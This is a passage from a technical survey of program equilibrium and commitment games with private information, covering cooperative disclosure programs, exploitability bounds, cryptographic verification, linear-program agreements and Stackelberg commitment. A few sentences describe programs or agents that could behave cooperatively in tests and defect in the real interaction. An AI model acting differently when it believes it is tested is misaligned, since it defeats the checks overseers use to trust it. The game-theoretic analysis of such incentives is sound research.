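Unlike Tennenholtz's program, this one doesn't depend on how its counterpart is written. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, that this kind of robustness is still an intuitive notion in the literature, without a formal definition.

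Oesterheld's program also cooperates with programs that look for a proof that their counterpart will cooperate. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of an opaque program, such as a large neural network, but that one can run it without understanding how it works. One drawback of Oesterheld's program is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect against it.

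### Adding disclosure

With private information, a program may need to know everyone's type before it can work out the agreed action. It therefore has to check both whether its counterpart discloses and how it acts, which takes two calls instead of one. Suppose each call stops with probability ε, independently of the others, and otherwise makes two more calls. The probability x that all the calls eventually stop is the smaller solution of

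x = ε + (1 − ε)x²,

which is ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below one half. At ε = 0.01, the programs would finish only about 1 percent of the time. The same problem arises with three players and known payoffs, because each program then has to run two others.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a shared random signal that makes all copies stop together. The calls that determine the real actions are at level 1, the calls they make are at level 2, and so on. The signal supplies a random number U_L between 0 and 1 for each level L. Every call at level L can read U_L and U_{L+1}, but not L, because a program that could read its level could cooperate in tests and defect at level 1.

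The program has two kinds of call. A response call chooses an action, as follows:

1. If U_{L+1} is at least ε, run the disclosure calls of all the other players. If any of them withholds its type, play the punishment.
2. If they all disclose and U_L is below ε, play the agreed action without checking anything else.
3. If they all disclose and U_L is at least ε, run their response calls too. Play the agreed action if they all play theirs, and the punishment otherwise.
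4. If U_{L+1} is below ε, run truncated versions of the disclosure calls, which stop as soon as they try to run another program. Play the agreed action if they all disclose, and the punishment otherwise.

A disclosure call decides who sees the proof of its owner's type:

1. If U_L is below ε, disclose to everyone.
2. Otherwise, run the disclosure and response calls of all the other players. If they all disclose and play their agreed actions, disclose to everyone.
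3. If not, disclose only to players who disclose in return and who either play the punishment or are at a level where U_{L+1} is below ε.

The last rule lets the punishers learn one another's types, which they may need in order to coordinate the punishment.

Suppose two copies meet, and U₅ and U₆ are the first two successive numbers below ε. At level 5, the disclosure calls disclose at once. The response calls at that level run truncated disclosure calls at level 6, which also disclose at once, so the response calls play the agreed action. The calls at level 4 therefore find that their counterparts disclose and cooperate, and do the same. The same happens at levels 3, 2 and 1, so both players carry out the agreement. Two successive numbers below ε are certain to occur eventually.

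The calls are truncated because a deviator's disclosure program might otherwise keep running other programs and prevent the response calls from finishing. With truncation, three successive numbers below ε are enough to stop all the programs, provided that the deviator's program stops whenever the programs it runs do.

### What a deviator can gain

The program is slightly exploitable because it sometimes cooperates without a full check. DiGiovanni and Clifton state that no type can gain more than

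δ = u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

by deviating, where u is the highest payoff in the game. The reason is that U₁ and U₂ are both at least ε with probability (1 − ε)², and the other players then punish the deviator. In the remaining cases the deviator gets at most u. If its payoff from the agreement is x, it therefore expects at most

(1 − (1 − ε)²)u + (1 − ε)²x

from deviating. This is less than x + δ if payoffs are measured on a scale that starts at zero.

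A smaller ε reduces the possible gain but makes the programs run for longer. With two copies, the average depth of the calls is about 1/ε²:

| ε | Bound on the gain when u = 1 | Average depth, Oesterheld's program | Average depth, disclosure program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 0.02 | 100 | 10,000 |
| **0.05** | 0.11 | 20 | 400 |
| **0.1** | 0.23 | 10 | 100 |

The number of calls can double at each level, so it can be much larger than the depth. If ε is below one half, the average number of calls is infinite, even though the programs are certain to stop. A computer could avoid this by storing answers and reusing them, since calls of the same kind at the same level have the same inputs. For the simpler program, Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a compiler could recognise when two programs merely call each other, and draw the number of rounds directly.

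The small gain matters only if an agreement is barely better than punishment. In the war example without a weak point, a strong country 2 gets 0.7 from the agreement and 0.6 from fighting. At ε = 0.01, it expects at most 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.608 from deviating, so it keeps to the agreement.

The bound also needs a condition missing from the theorem. In the fighting game, suppose the players agree to toss a fair coin to decide who fights and who relinquishes. This gives each an expected payoff of 5. The row player instead submits a program that always fights. If the coin chooses the row player to fight, the column player's program detects the agreed action and relinquishes, so the row player gets 10. If it chooses the column player, the column player's program punishes by fighting, and the row player gets 2 instead of 0. The row player's expected payoff is therefore 6, 1 more than under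 the agreement, however small ε is. Devices that recognise exact copies avoid this problem because they punish the row player whichever way the coin falls.

A program could catch this deviation by running its counterpart with both results of the coin toss. It is harder to catch a player who accepts the agreement only with types it would rather not fight. Suppose country 2 gets a share of 0.6 whatever its type, and both types are equally likely. Country 1 then gets 0.4, the same as it would expect from fighting both types. But if its program accepts the agreement when country 2 is strong and fights when country 2 is weak, it expects 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. Country 2's program may withhold its proof when a test run shows that country 1 would fight, but withholding it reveals that country 2 is weak. Country 2's program also can't test how country 1 would treat the other type, because it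 can't fake that type's proof.

Players can rule out such selective acceptance if each prefers the agreement to punishment for every signal and every combination of types. Dividing the territory by strength meets this condition, since country 1 gets 0.7 instead of 0.6 against a weak army and 0.3 instead of 0.2 against a strong one. But the condition is stricter than interim individual rationality, so programs that evaluate one another by their actions may support fewer agreements than the abstract devices.

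Truncation also makes the program less tolerant, because a counterpart that has to run another program before it discloses fails the truncated check, even if it would have disclosed. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* describes this as a drawback that occurs with low probability. But a counterpart that copies what it sees can pass the punishment back up to level 1, so programs that use their own random numbers instead of the shared signal may fail to cooperate much more often. The programs can be written differently, but they must still specify the same agreement.

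### What players would have to prove

The disclosure program relies on everyone being able to read the code that will actually run, but a player could publish a cooperative program and run a different one. If the agreement concerns payments, a smart contract can solve this by holding the money and executing the published code. An army is harder to put under a program's control, so a country's generals might attack even if the country proves that its program's output was peace.

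Published code can also give away the private information it is supposed to protect. If the army's strength is written in the program, country 1 can read it before committing to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a player could lose its private information without learning anything in return.

Some private payoffs may also be impossible for an outsider to check. Inspectors can count tanks, but they can't observe how much a government minds losing soldiers. If it minds less than country 1 thinks, fighting is worth more to it than country 1 thinks, but it has no document that proves this. Similarly, the diaries of the colleagues who have to send someone to a meeting show whether they have other appointments, but not how much those appointments are worth to them.

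Delegating the decision to a program doesn't remove this difficulty. If a program contains a number for the value of its owner's time, the owner can prove that the number is in the code. But the owner could have written any number there, so the proof is no better evidence of the true value than the owner's own report. If the program is a neural network, it may not contain such a number.

Players could instead use practice rounds to test what a program accepts. But as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, testing deters opportunistic behaviour only if a program can't distinguish the tests from the real interaction. An owner who wants to seem tough can also submit a program that acts like a tough player in both.

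Many types have one part that players can prove and another that they can only report. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider a related case, in which players first disclose whatever they choose and then use devices that cannot disclose anything. They prove that an agreement then needs to be incentive compatible only with respect to what remains private. For example, if country 2 proves its strength but keeps its weak point secret, the agreement can depend on its strength without giving it a reason to lie about the weak point.

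### Ways to keep code and types private

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that players could write modular programs, publishing the part that contains their strategy and hiding the part that contains their private information. Readers could then see how the program would treat each type without learning its owner's type. But this doesn't prove what the hidden part contains, so the players would also need some assurance that it only supplies the type and doesn't otherwise change the program's behaviour.

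Their other suggestion is for AI agents that can copy themselves. The agents put copies in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only the actions and disclosures that the agents' devices prescribe. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent's device withholds, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that this needs no mediator, since the agents and their copies make all the strategic decisions. However, the agents must trust the box and whoever built it, and each must be sure that the others have put in true copies of themselves.

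Secure multi-party computation could replace the box with cryptography. It lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs without learning anything about one another's inputs beyond what the result reveals. The two colleagues could each enter the value of their time and learn only who should attend the meeting. This gives them the confidential channel that a mechanism designer would provide, but a free colleague can still enter 3 instead of 0.5, and the result will be computed from that false value. Players who use this method alone therefore still need an incentive-compatible agreement. They also need to commit before they start, because in many two-party protocols one side can see the result first and then stop.

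Zero-knowledge proofs can establish more about the inputs. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. For example, a firm could prove that it holds an invoice signed by its supplier for less than 50 dollars a unit, while keeping the exact price secret. It could also fix a hidden program and a hidden input in advance, and later prove that the program produces a particular action from that input. The proof about the invoice shows that the supplier signed a price below 50 dollars, but the other players still have to trust the supplier that this price is real.

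These proofs could change which kind of disclosure players need. Country 2 needed conditional disclosure because inspectors who assessed its army would also see its weak point. If a source that both countries trusted had signed separate records of the army's strength and of the weak point, country 2 could prove its strength without revealing the weak point. Cryptographers have also designed proofs that convince only a chosen recipient, because the recipient could have produced the same proof without knowing whether the statement was true. Players could therefore prove their types to those who have committed without giving them evidence that would convince anyone else.

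| Method | What it can keep private | What it can establish | What players still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modular code** | the type | how the published part treats each type | the hidden part and the type it contains |
| **Sealed box** | the code and the type | what the copies' code contains | the box, and that the copies are true |
| **Secure multi-party computation** | the inputs | that the result follows from the inputs | that the inputs are true |
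| **Zero-knowledge proof** | everything except the statement proved | a statement about the hidden data | whoever vouches for the data |

None of these methods can verify a preference that has left no record. Conditional disclosure can therefore replace incentive compatibility for an army's strength or a firm's recorded costs, but not for how much a player values peace or free time. Suitable programs may be hard to build even for facts that players can prove. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* leaves open how to implement the disclosure program with machine learning, and warns that separately trained neural networks may be unable to interpret each other's commitments.

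### Uncertainty about the program instead of the payoffs

Duclaux and colleagues study players who know each other's payoffs but may not be able to read each other's programs. Each program receives a belief about its counterpart, which assigns a probability to every program the counterpart might be. A transparency map determines this belief from the counterpart's actual program. If the map always identifies the counterpart exactly, programs can respond to each other's text, as in Tennenholtz's model. If it produces the same belief for every counterpart, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the default game.

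Some information about programs is useless. Suppose a program can detect only which programming language its counterpart uses, and that players can write a program for any behaviour in every language. A player who is supposed to cooperate can then switch undetected to a program in the same language that defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such undetectable changes and don't randomise over programs, they can reach only the equilibria of the default game that don't involve randomising.

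They also ran experiments with eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. One of the programs cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its counterpart will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate if they search through long enough proofs, even though this seems circular. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it is provable, both copies find the proof and cooperate, which makes it true.

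With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In one, both players always cooperate, and in another they always defect. The third contains a single equilibrium in which players randomise over programs, both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every simulated population with full transparency ended in full cooperation.

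Duclaux and colleagues then varied transparency, measured as the share of uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the belief removes. A program cooperates if it assigns a high enough probability to facing a counterpart it would cooperate with. They call the required probability the program's caution. For example, a program with a caution of 0.8 defects if that probability is only 0.75.

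When caution is 0.8 and beliefs are based on how similarly programs behave, every equilibrium has mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation exists, and every simulated population reaches it. When caution is 0.5, cooperation requires a transparency of only 0.14, or 0.07 if beliefs are based on how similar the programs' code is. When caution is 1, cooperation requires full transparency.

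These figures assume one answer to an unsolved mathematical question about the length of certain proofs, which affects how some of the programs respond to each other. When Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with the other answer, full cooperation still occurred at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold. The beliefs in their model come from the transparency map, not from how often players choose each program, so they differ from beliefs that players derive from a common prior.

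In these experiments, transparency helps because it lets a program respond when its counterpart is likely to defect. But reading a program doesn't necessarily reveal the payoffs of the player who submitted it. If a weak row player in the fighting game submits the same program as a tough one, the column player can read every line and predict every action correctly, but still won't know that the row player is weak.

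## Which solution concepts remain workable

A description of the possible agreements is workable for people if they can state it briefly and check it by hand in small cases, and for computers if they can use it to find an agreement in reasonable time. The three conditions in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* are workable for both. The conditions for public contracts are also exact, but the work of checking them grows very quickly with the number of types.

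### Agreements as linear programs

The three conditions form a linear program if the computer solves for the allocation and the punishments together. A linear program is the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving only sums of the unknowns multiplied by known constants. Computers solve such problems quickly, even with thousands of unknowns.

Suppose each of two players has types 1 and 2. Let μ(a, b | j, k) be the probability of actions a and b under the agreement when player 1 has type j and player 2 has type k. Let τ₂(b | k) be the probability that type k of player 2 plays b to punish player 1, and let q(k | j) be the probability that type j of player 1 gives to type k of player 2. The conditions for player 1 are

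x₁(j) = Σ q(k | j) μ(a, b | j, k) u₁(j, k, a, b) for j = 1 and 2;

x₁(1) ≥ Σ q(k | 1) μ(a, b | 2, k) u₁(1, k, a, b);

x₁(2) ≥ Σ q(k | 2) μ(a, b | 1, k) u₁(2, k, a, b);

x₁(j) ≥ Σ q(k | j) τ₂(b | k) u₁(j, k, a, b) for j = 1 and 2 and every action a.

The sums run over k, a and b in the first three lines and over k and b in the last. The first line defines the payoffs, the next two make honesty worthwhile, and the last deters refusal. Player 2's conditions have the same form, and the probabilities in each lottery must add up to 1. Interim individual rationality requires the agreement to give a player at least as much as their best reply to the punishment would. The payoff from that best reply is a maximum, which is not linear, so we write a separate linear inequality for each action a.

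If each player has two actions, the program has 16 unknown probabilities for the allocation and 8 for the punishments. It has four inequalities for honesty and eight for refusal. With three or more players, the program stays linear if the punishers can coordinate their random choices. If they must randomise separately, the conditions contain products of unknown probabilities.

The program can also find the best agreement by some measure, such as the players' total payoff. Suppose the two colleagues who need to send someone to a committee meeting are each free with probability 0.8. The simplest plan fails because a free colleague would claim to be busy. In the program's solution, when exactly one colleague is free, that colleague attends six times in seven and otherwise nobody goes. The colleagues' expected total payoff is 3.37, compared with 3.44 if they knew each other's types.

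Leaving the committee unattended is wasteful, but it makes claiming to be busy less attractive. Myerson explains such waste in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* using what he calls virtual utility. The best plan is the one we would choose if a busy colleague's payoff were lower by some multiple of what a free colleague would get in the same position. Sending the free colleague to the meeting then counts for less, because it would also reward a free colleague who falsely claimed to be busy.

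Myerson also gives an example in which players have no private information but cannot bind themselves:

| | Column plays x₂ | Column plays y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays x₁** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays y₁** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

A mediator can choose a pair of actions at random and privately tell each player its own action, but the players must want to obey. This requirement is also linear, and the best equal payoffs it allows are 3.33 each. With binding contracts the players can get 4 each, because either can hold the other to 1 if the other deviates. Commitment thus replaces the requirement that players want to obey with a weaker one, that they do no better by refusing the contract.

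The number of players is a more serious obstacle. Ten players with two types and two actions each have 1,024 combinations of types and as many combinations of actions, so the allocation alone contains more than a million probabilities. Each player's payoff table is just as long, so the program is still fast relative to the size of the table. But people can often describe a game with many players in a few lines, and then the program is far larger than the description.

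If players can prove their types to those who have committed, as DiGiovanni and Clifton assume, the inequalities that ensure honesty disappear and the rest of the program stays the same.

### Searching over what contracts reveal

The conditions of Peters and Szentes require searching over the ways a player's contracts can divide its types into groups. Three types can be divided in five ways, since all three can share a contract, each can have its own, or any one can have its own while the other two share. Ten types can be divided in 115,975 ways, so two players with ten types each have more than 13 billion pairs of divisions.

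In the three-type game, if players do not randomise over contracts, they do best when two types share a contract and the third reveals itself. Checking only the two extreme divisions, one contract for all types and one for each, can therefore miss the best arrangement.

For each division, the players must also deter every commitment a deviator could make. With two actions, a deviator can commit to either one or leave both open, separately for each group it might read. That gives 27 possible commitments against three groups and 59,049 against ten. Each type of the deviator can choose a different one, so the conditions must hold for every type and every commitment.

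If nothing restricts how the others punish after a deviation, it is enough to consider a deviator who leaves all its actions open, but the search over divisions into groups remains. Even when the groups are fixed, the problem is generally not linear, because when players choose their remaining actions separately, their unknown probabilities are multiplied together. These counts show how long an exhaustive search would take, but they don't rule out a faster method. With independent private values, the search is unnecessary because public contracts can support everything that satisfies the linear program.

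Agreements that fall back on the default game raise a different difficulty, because the conditions of Celik and Peters depend on what each player would get in that game after every possible statement. In the cartel example, a short formula gives these profits for any belief, but in a general game someone would have to compute an equilibrium for each belief and choose one if there were several.

### Committing against an unknown opponent

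Computer scientists have mostly studied commitment by one side. A leader announces a strategy, which may be randomized, and a follower then plays its best reply. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that the leader's best random strategy is easy to compute when there is a single follower whose payoffs the leader knows. For each possible reply, a linear program finds the leader's best strategy among those that make that reply the follower's best. The leader then picks the best of these strategies.

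If the follower may have several types, the leader must consider a reply for each type. With ten types and five possible replies, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations to check. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the leader's best commitment is NP-hard, so no method is fast on every such game unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

The leader's problem is hard because the leader must use one strategy against all follower types, and a small change in that strategy can make a type switch to a different reply. In the linear program for two-sided commitment, players report their types and bind themselves to the agreed actions, so none of the constraints depends on such a switch.

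*Commitment with Signaling under Double-sided Information Asymmetry* (Li and Zhu, 2022) gives an example with two types. A large firm wants to keep a start-up out of its market. The start-up sells product 1 with probability 0.55 and product 2 with probability 0.45, and only the start-up knows which. The firm can concentrate on either product or on neither. A start-up that enters loses 1 if the firm has concentrated on its product, and otherwise gains 2 from product 1 or 1 from product 2. The firm gets 1 if the start-up stays out and 0 if it enters.

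The firm must concentrate on product 1 at least two-thirds of the time to keep out a start-up with that product, and on product 2 at least half the time to keep out a start-up with that one. It can't do both, so it deters the more likely type of start-up, and its expected payoff is 0.55.

Li and Zhu then let the firm ask for the start-up's type and send a signal about its own choice. The firm concentrates on each product half the time. If the start-up reports product 2, the firm reveals nothing and the start-up stays out. If it reports product 1, the firm sends a warning whenever it has concentrated on product 1 and half the time when it has concentrated on product 2. A start-up that receives the warning thinks that it faces competition with probability 2/3, and stays out. With honest reports, the firm expects

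0.45 + 0.55 × 3/4 = 0.8625.

But a start-up with product 2 would rather report product 1, enter when it receives the warning, and stay out when it doesn't. If it does, the firm's payoff falls to 0.525, less than it would get without signals.

The firm can do better with a scheme that makes honesty worthwhile. It concentrates on product 1 with probability 6/11, on product 2 with probability 4/11, and on neither with probability 1/11, and it recommends whether to enter. The recommendation is to stay out in the following cases:

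| Reported product | When the firm concentrates on product 1 | When it concentrates on product 2 | When it concentrates on neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | always | three times in four | never |
| **2** | two times in three | always | never |

Neither type gains by lying or by ignoring the recommendation, and the firm expects 0.777, the most it can get from any such scheme. The firm chooses a separate set of signals for each report, so a linear program can find this solution. Here again, asking for reports makes the problem easier to compute.

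Since 2006, researchers have written the problem without signals as a mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Solving such a program can take very long in the worst case but is often much faster than checking every combination. Other work changes what the leader can do or what it knows. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) let the leader also promise payments that depend on the outcome. They find fast algorithms for some cases and show that others are NP-hard. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* considers followers who break ties against the leader, as a start-up might if it were indifferent between entering and staying out.

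A leader who doesn't know how likely each type is can learn by playing repeatedly. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) measures the leader's regret, which is its total loss compared with using the best fixed commitment from the start. After T rounds against n followers with K types each, regret grows roughly like

√(min{nK, L} × T),

where L is the number of the leader's actions, provided that the followers' types are independent and the leader sees them after each round. Average regret per round therefore tends to zero. If types are correlated, Kⁿ replaces nK. With ten followers and two types each, this changes 20 to 1,024, although a leader with few actions is unaffected because L is then the smaller number. Learning is thus possible without seeing every combination of types, but the computation still grows exponentially with L. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg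 Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) takes up the harder case in which the leader doesn't know the types themselves.

### Repeated games with uniform punishments

Players who cannot sign contracts but meet repeatedly can punish a deviation in later rounds. With private information, such games can have very complicated equilibria, in which players gradually reveal information about their types. Forges and Salomon show that the games are much simpler when each player's type affects only its own payoff, types are independent, and a uniform punishment exists against every player. Players in these games don't discount the future, so they care only about their long-run average payoff.

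In these games, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs as one in which all players reveal their types in the first round. As play continues, the players' beliefs settle and their actions stop conveying new information. From then on, they lose nothing by revealing their types, because nobody's payoff depends on another player's type. Since any finite number of rounds has no effect on the long-run average payoff, they also lose nothing by revealing them in the first round.

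An allocation μ can therefore be an equilibrium if and only if

xᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ E[ max{uᵢ(tᵢ, μ(sᵢ, t₋ᵢ)), vᵢ(tᵢ)} | tᵢ ] for all types tᵢ and sᵢ,

where vᵢ(tᵢ) is the type's minmax payoff. The right-hand side is what a liar gets if it learns the others' types and then either follows the plan or abandons it and accepts the punishment. A computer can check this condition with a linear program too, by using an extra unknown for each maximum.

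Forges and Salomon compare this condition with binding commitment in an example adapted from Koren. Two players have different favourite actions. A normal type gets 3 if both play its favourite, 1 if both play the other action, and 0 if they don't match. A stubborn type gets 3 from its favourite and 1 from the other action, whatever its partner does. If both players are normal, they toss a coin to decide whose favourite they both play. If only one is stubborn, both play that player's favourite. If both are stubborn, each plays its own favourite.

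Let p be the probability that the other player is normal. A normal player expects 1 + p from honesty and 3p from falsely claiming to be stubborn, so players who have bound themselves can use the plan if p is at most 1/2. In the repeated game, a liar who meets a stubborn player can abandon the plan and get 3/4 instead of 0. This raises the expected payoff from lying, so the plan works only if p is at most 1/5.

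The committee example may have no equilibrium in the undiscounted repeated game. Suppose a busy colleague's time is worth 6 instead of 3. Busy colleagues can secure 6 by staying away, so a free colleague paired with a busy one must do most of the attending. A free colleague who pretends to be busy then gets at least 1.29 against another free colleague, while two honest free colleagues get at most 1.25 each on average. Against a busy colleague, the liar can still get 1 by attending. An honest free colleague can get slightly more than 1 there, but not enough to make honesty worthwhile if the probability of being free is above 1/3. If a busy colleague's time is worth 3, an equilibrium exists at every probability, but it is wasteful. For example, when only one colleague is free, the free one can attend half the time and the busy one a quarter of the time, while nobody attends the rest of the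 time.

The simple description fails if players discount the future even slightly. Waiting is then costly, and an equilibrium always exists. Forges and Salomon construct equilibria in which both free colleagues hold out, as busy ones would, until one gives in and does the attending from then on. The result depends on reputation. Suppose one colleague is free with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.8. As they become very patient, the payoff of the first when free approaches 1 in one such equilibrium, and that of the second approaches

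1 + (1 − 0.1/0.2) × 0.5 = 1.25.

The first colleague gives in immediately half the time, because the second is more likely to be busy. These equilibria exist even when the undiscounted game has none, so the undiscounted condition is a poor guide to games with very patient players. The case of a single informed player with two types is simpler and better understood. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* shows that patient players in this case need to reveal information in only a limited number of rounds to approximate every equilibrium payoff, and it describes the possible payoffs geometrically in a form that a computer can use.

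### What players have to believe

Bayesian equilibrium requires players to have beliefs about each other's types. It exists in every finite game, and with confidential devices it supports everything that satisfies the linear program. However, it doesn't require sensible behaviour after a move that nobody expected.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires players to have beliefs at every point where they might have to act, and to do as well as they can given those beliefs. This makes no difference to the two-player devices with fall-back actions, because the devices carry out the punishment and players have no decisions left. It matters when players still choose actions or send messages after reading the contracts, as in the reciprocal contracts of Peters.

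The definition must also specify which beliefs are reasonable after a surprise. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) uses a version by Giacomo Bonanno that ranks all possible histories of the game in a single order of plausibility. A player who can't tell which of several histories has occurred must give positive probability to the most plausible of them and none to the others. Every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind.

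Konicki and colleagues have an algorithm that plays a two-player game against itself many times. At each decision point, it shifts towards actions that would have given higher payoffs in earlier rounds, while keeping the beliefs consistent with such a ranking. They prove that it finds an equilibrium when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Agreements are worthwhile only when both players can gain. They have no proof for games of that kind, but the algorithm performed well in experiments on two classes of them.

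A stricter solution concept can be as easy to compute as a looser one. Myerson's proper equilibrium requires players to make worse mistakes much less often than milder ones. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) notes that finding one in a two-player game written as a payoff table is complete for the class PPAD. Finding an ordinary (Nash) equilibrium of such a game is equally hard, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast general method exists. Finding an agreement between players who can bind themselves is easier than either, because it only requires solving a linear program.

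Ex post equilibrium goes in the other direction and removes beliefs about types altogether. Each player's strategy must be a best reply whatever types the others have, as long as they follow their own strategies. For an agreement, honesty then has to satisfy

uᵢ(t, μ(t)) ≥ uᵢ(t, μ(sᵢ, t₋ᵢ)) for every combination of types t and every false report sᵢ.

If players must also prefer the agreement to refusal for every combination of types, the colleagues can no longer use the plan that maximises their total payoff when each is free with probability 0.8. The best ex post plan sends the free colleague two times in three and the busy one one time in six when only one is free. It works at every probability of being free, but its expected total payoff is lower:

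| Arrangement, when each colleague is free with probability 0.8 | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|
| **No commitment, both colleagues using the same strategy** | 3.00 |
| **Best ex post agreement** | 3.23 |
| **Best Bayesian agreement** | 3.37 |
| **Best agreement if both can prove their types** | 3.44 |

If a busy colleague's time is worth 6, no agreement satisfies the ex post conditions, for the same reason as in the repeated game, where the players also decide whether to stay in the agreement once they know each other's types.

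Ex post equilibrium still relies on the other players keeping to their strategies. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) examines when an outsider could remove this reliance as well, by promising payments that depend on the players' actions. For example, two users choose between a fast server, worth 6 to a user who has it alone, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a server halves its value to each user. The outsider promises to pay user 1 10 if both choose the fast server, and user 2 10 if both choose the slow one. User 1 now does better with the fast server whatever user 2 does, and user 2 does better with the slow one whatever user 1 does. They therefore choose different servers, and the outsider pays nothing. When players know each other's payoffs, an outsider can secure every equilibrium of a finite game in this way at no cost, provided each player has at least two strategies.

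With private types, the same approach can fail at any price. In another of their examples, player 1 should play U if it is one type and D if it is the other. If player 2 unexpectedly plays L, the first type gets 0 from U and 7 from D, and the second gets 5 from U and 4 from D. Let the outsider promise x for U and y for D in that case. The promises must satisfy

0 + x ≥ 7 + y and 5 + x ≤ 4 + y.

The first inequality requires x to exceed y by at least 7, and the second requires x to be less than y. The outsider sees only the actions, so it can't promise different payments to different types.

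Monderer and Tennenholtz find an exception in auctions of several goods where each bidder pays the loss that its presence causes the others. Bidders in these auctions can agree to bid only on certain bundles of goods. The outsider can see whether a bid keeps to those bundles but not whether it is honest. If the auction never gives bidders goods that add nothing to the value of their bids, a bidder who keeps to the agreed bundles gains nothing by lying. Similarly, the devices in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* recognise the agreed contract, but the players' honesty depends on incentives.

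### Learning the distribution of types

The conditions for Bayesian agreements assume that players know how likely each type is. In Tao and Xu's model, players learn this over time. They start with different beliefs about the distribution of types. New types are drawn each round, and players see everyone's types after the round ends. Under suitable conditions, each round has a unique equilibrium, and these equilibria approach the equilibrium for the true distribution at a rate that Tao and Xu calculate. Uniqueness requires that a player's own action affect that player's incentives more than all rivals' actions combined do.

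The colleagues could use such data to decide whether their simplest plan is safe, which it is only if the probability of being free is at most 2/3. If the true probability is 0.6, their estimate after 100 rounds has a standard error of about 0.035, so the limit is almost two standard errors away. However, if types become public after every round, the colleagues could also write contracts that penalise false reports, and they would no longer need the limit. Commitment is harder when types stay private and players have to infer the distribution from reports and actions that may be misleading.

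Tao and Xu also assume that each player knows the others' beliefs and attitudes to risk, and that players don't try to influence what others learn. Their results therefore relax the common prior but still require shared knowledge about beliefs.

The following table compares the main concepts for finite games. An agreement "always exists" if the players can at least reproduce an equilibrium of the default game.

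| Concept | What players must know or believe | Does it always exist? | How to find or check an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bayesian equilibrium, confidential devices** | the probabilities of types | yes | a linear program |
| **Bayesian equilibrium, conditional disclosure** | the probabilities of types | yes | a linear program without conditions on honesty |
| **Bayesian equilibrium, public contracts** | the probabilities of types | yes | a search over groups of types and deviations |
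| **Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, refusal leads to the default game** | the probabilities of types, and what to infer from a refusal | yes | equilibria of the default game for many beliefs |
| **Ex post equilibrium, with consent once types are known** | nothing about the probabilities | no | a linear program |
| **Undiscounted repetition with private values and uniform punishments** | the probabilities of types | no | a linear program |
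| **Commitment by a leader alone, one follower type** | the follower's payoffs | yes | a linear program for each reply |
| **Commitment by a leader alone, many follower types** | each type's payoffs and probability | yes | NP-hard |
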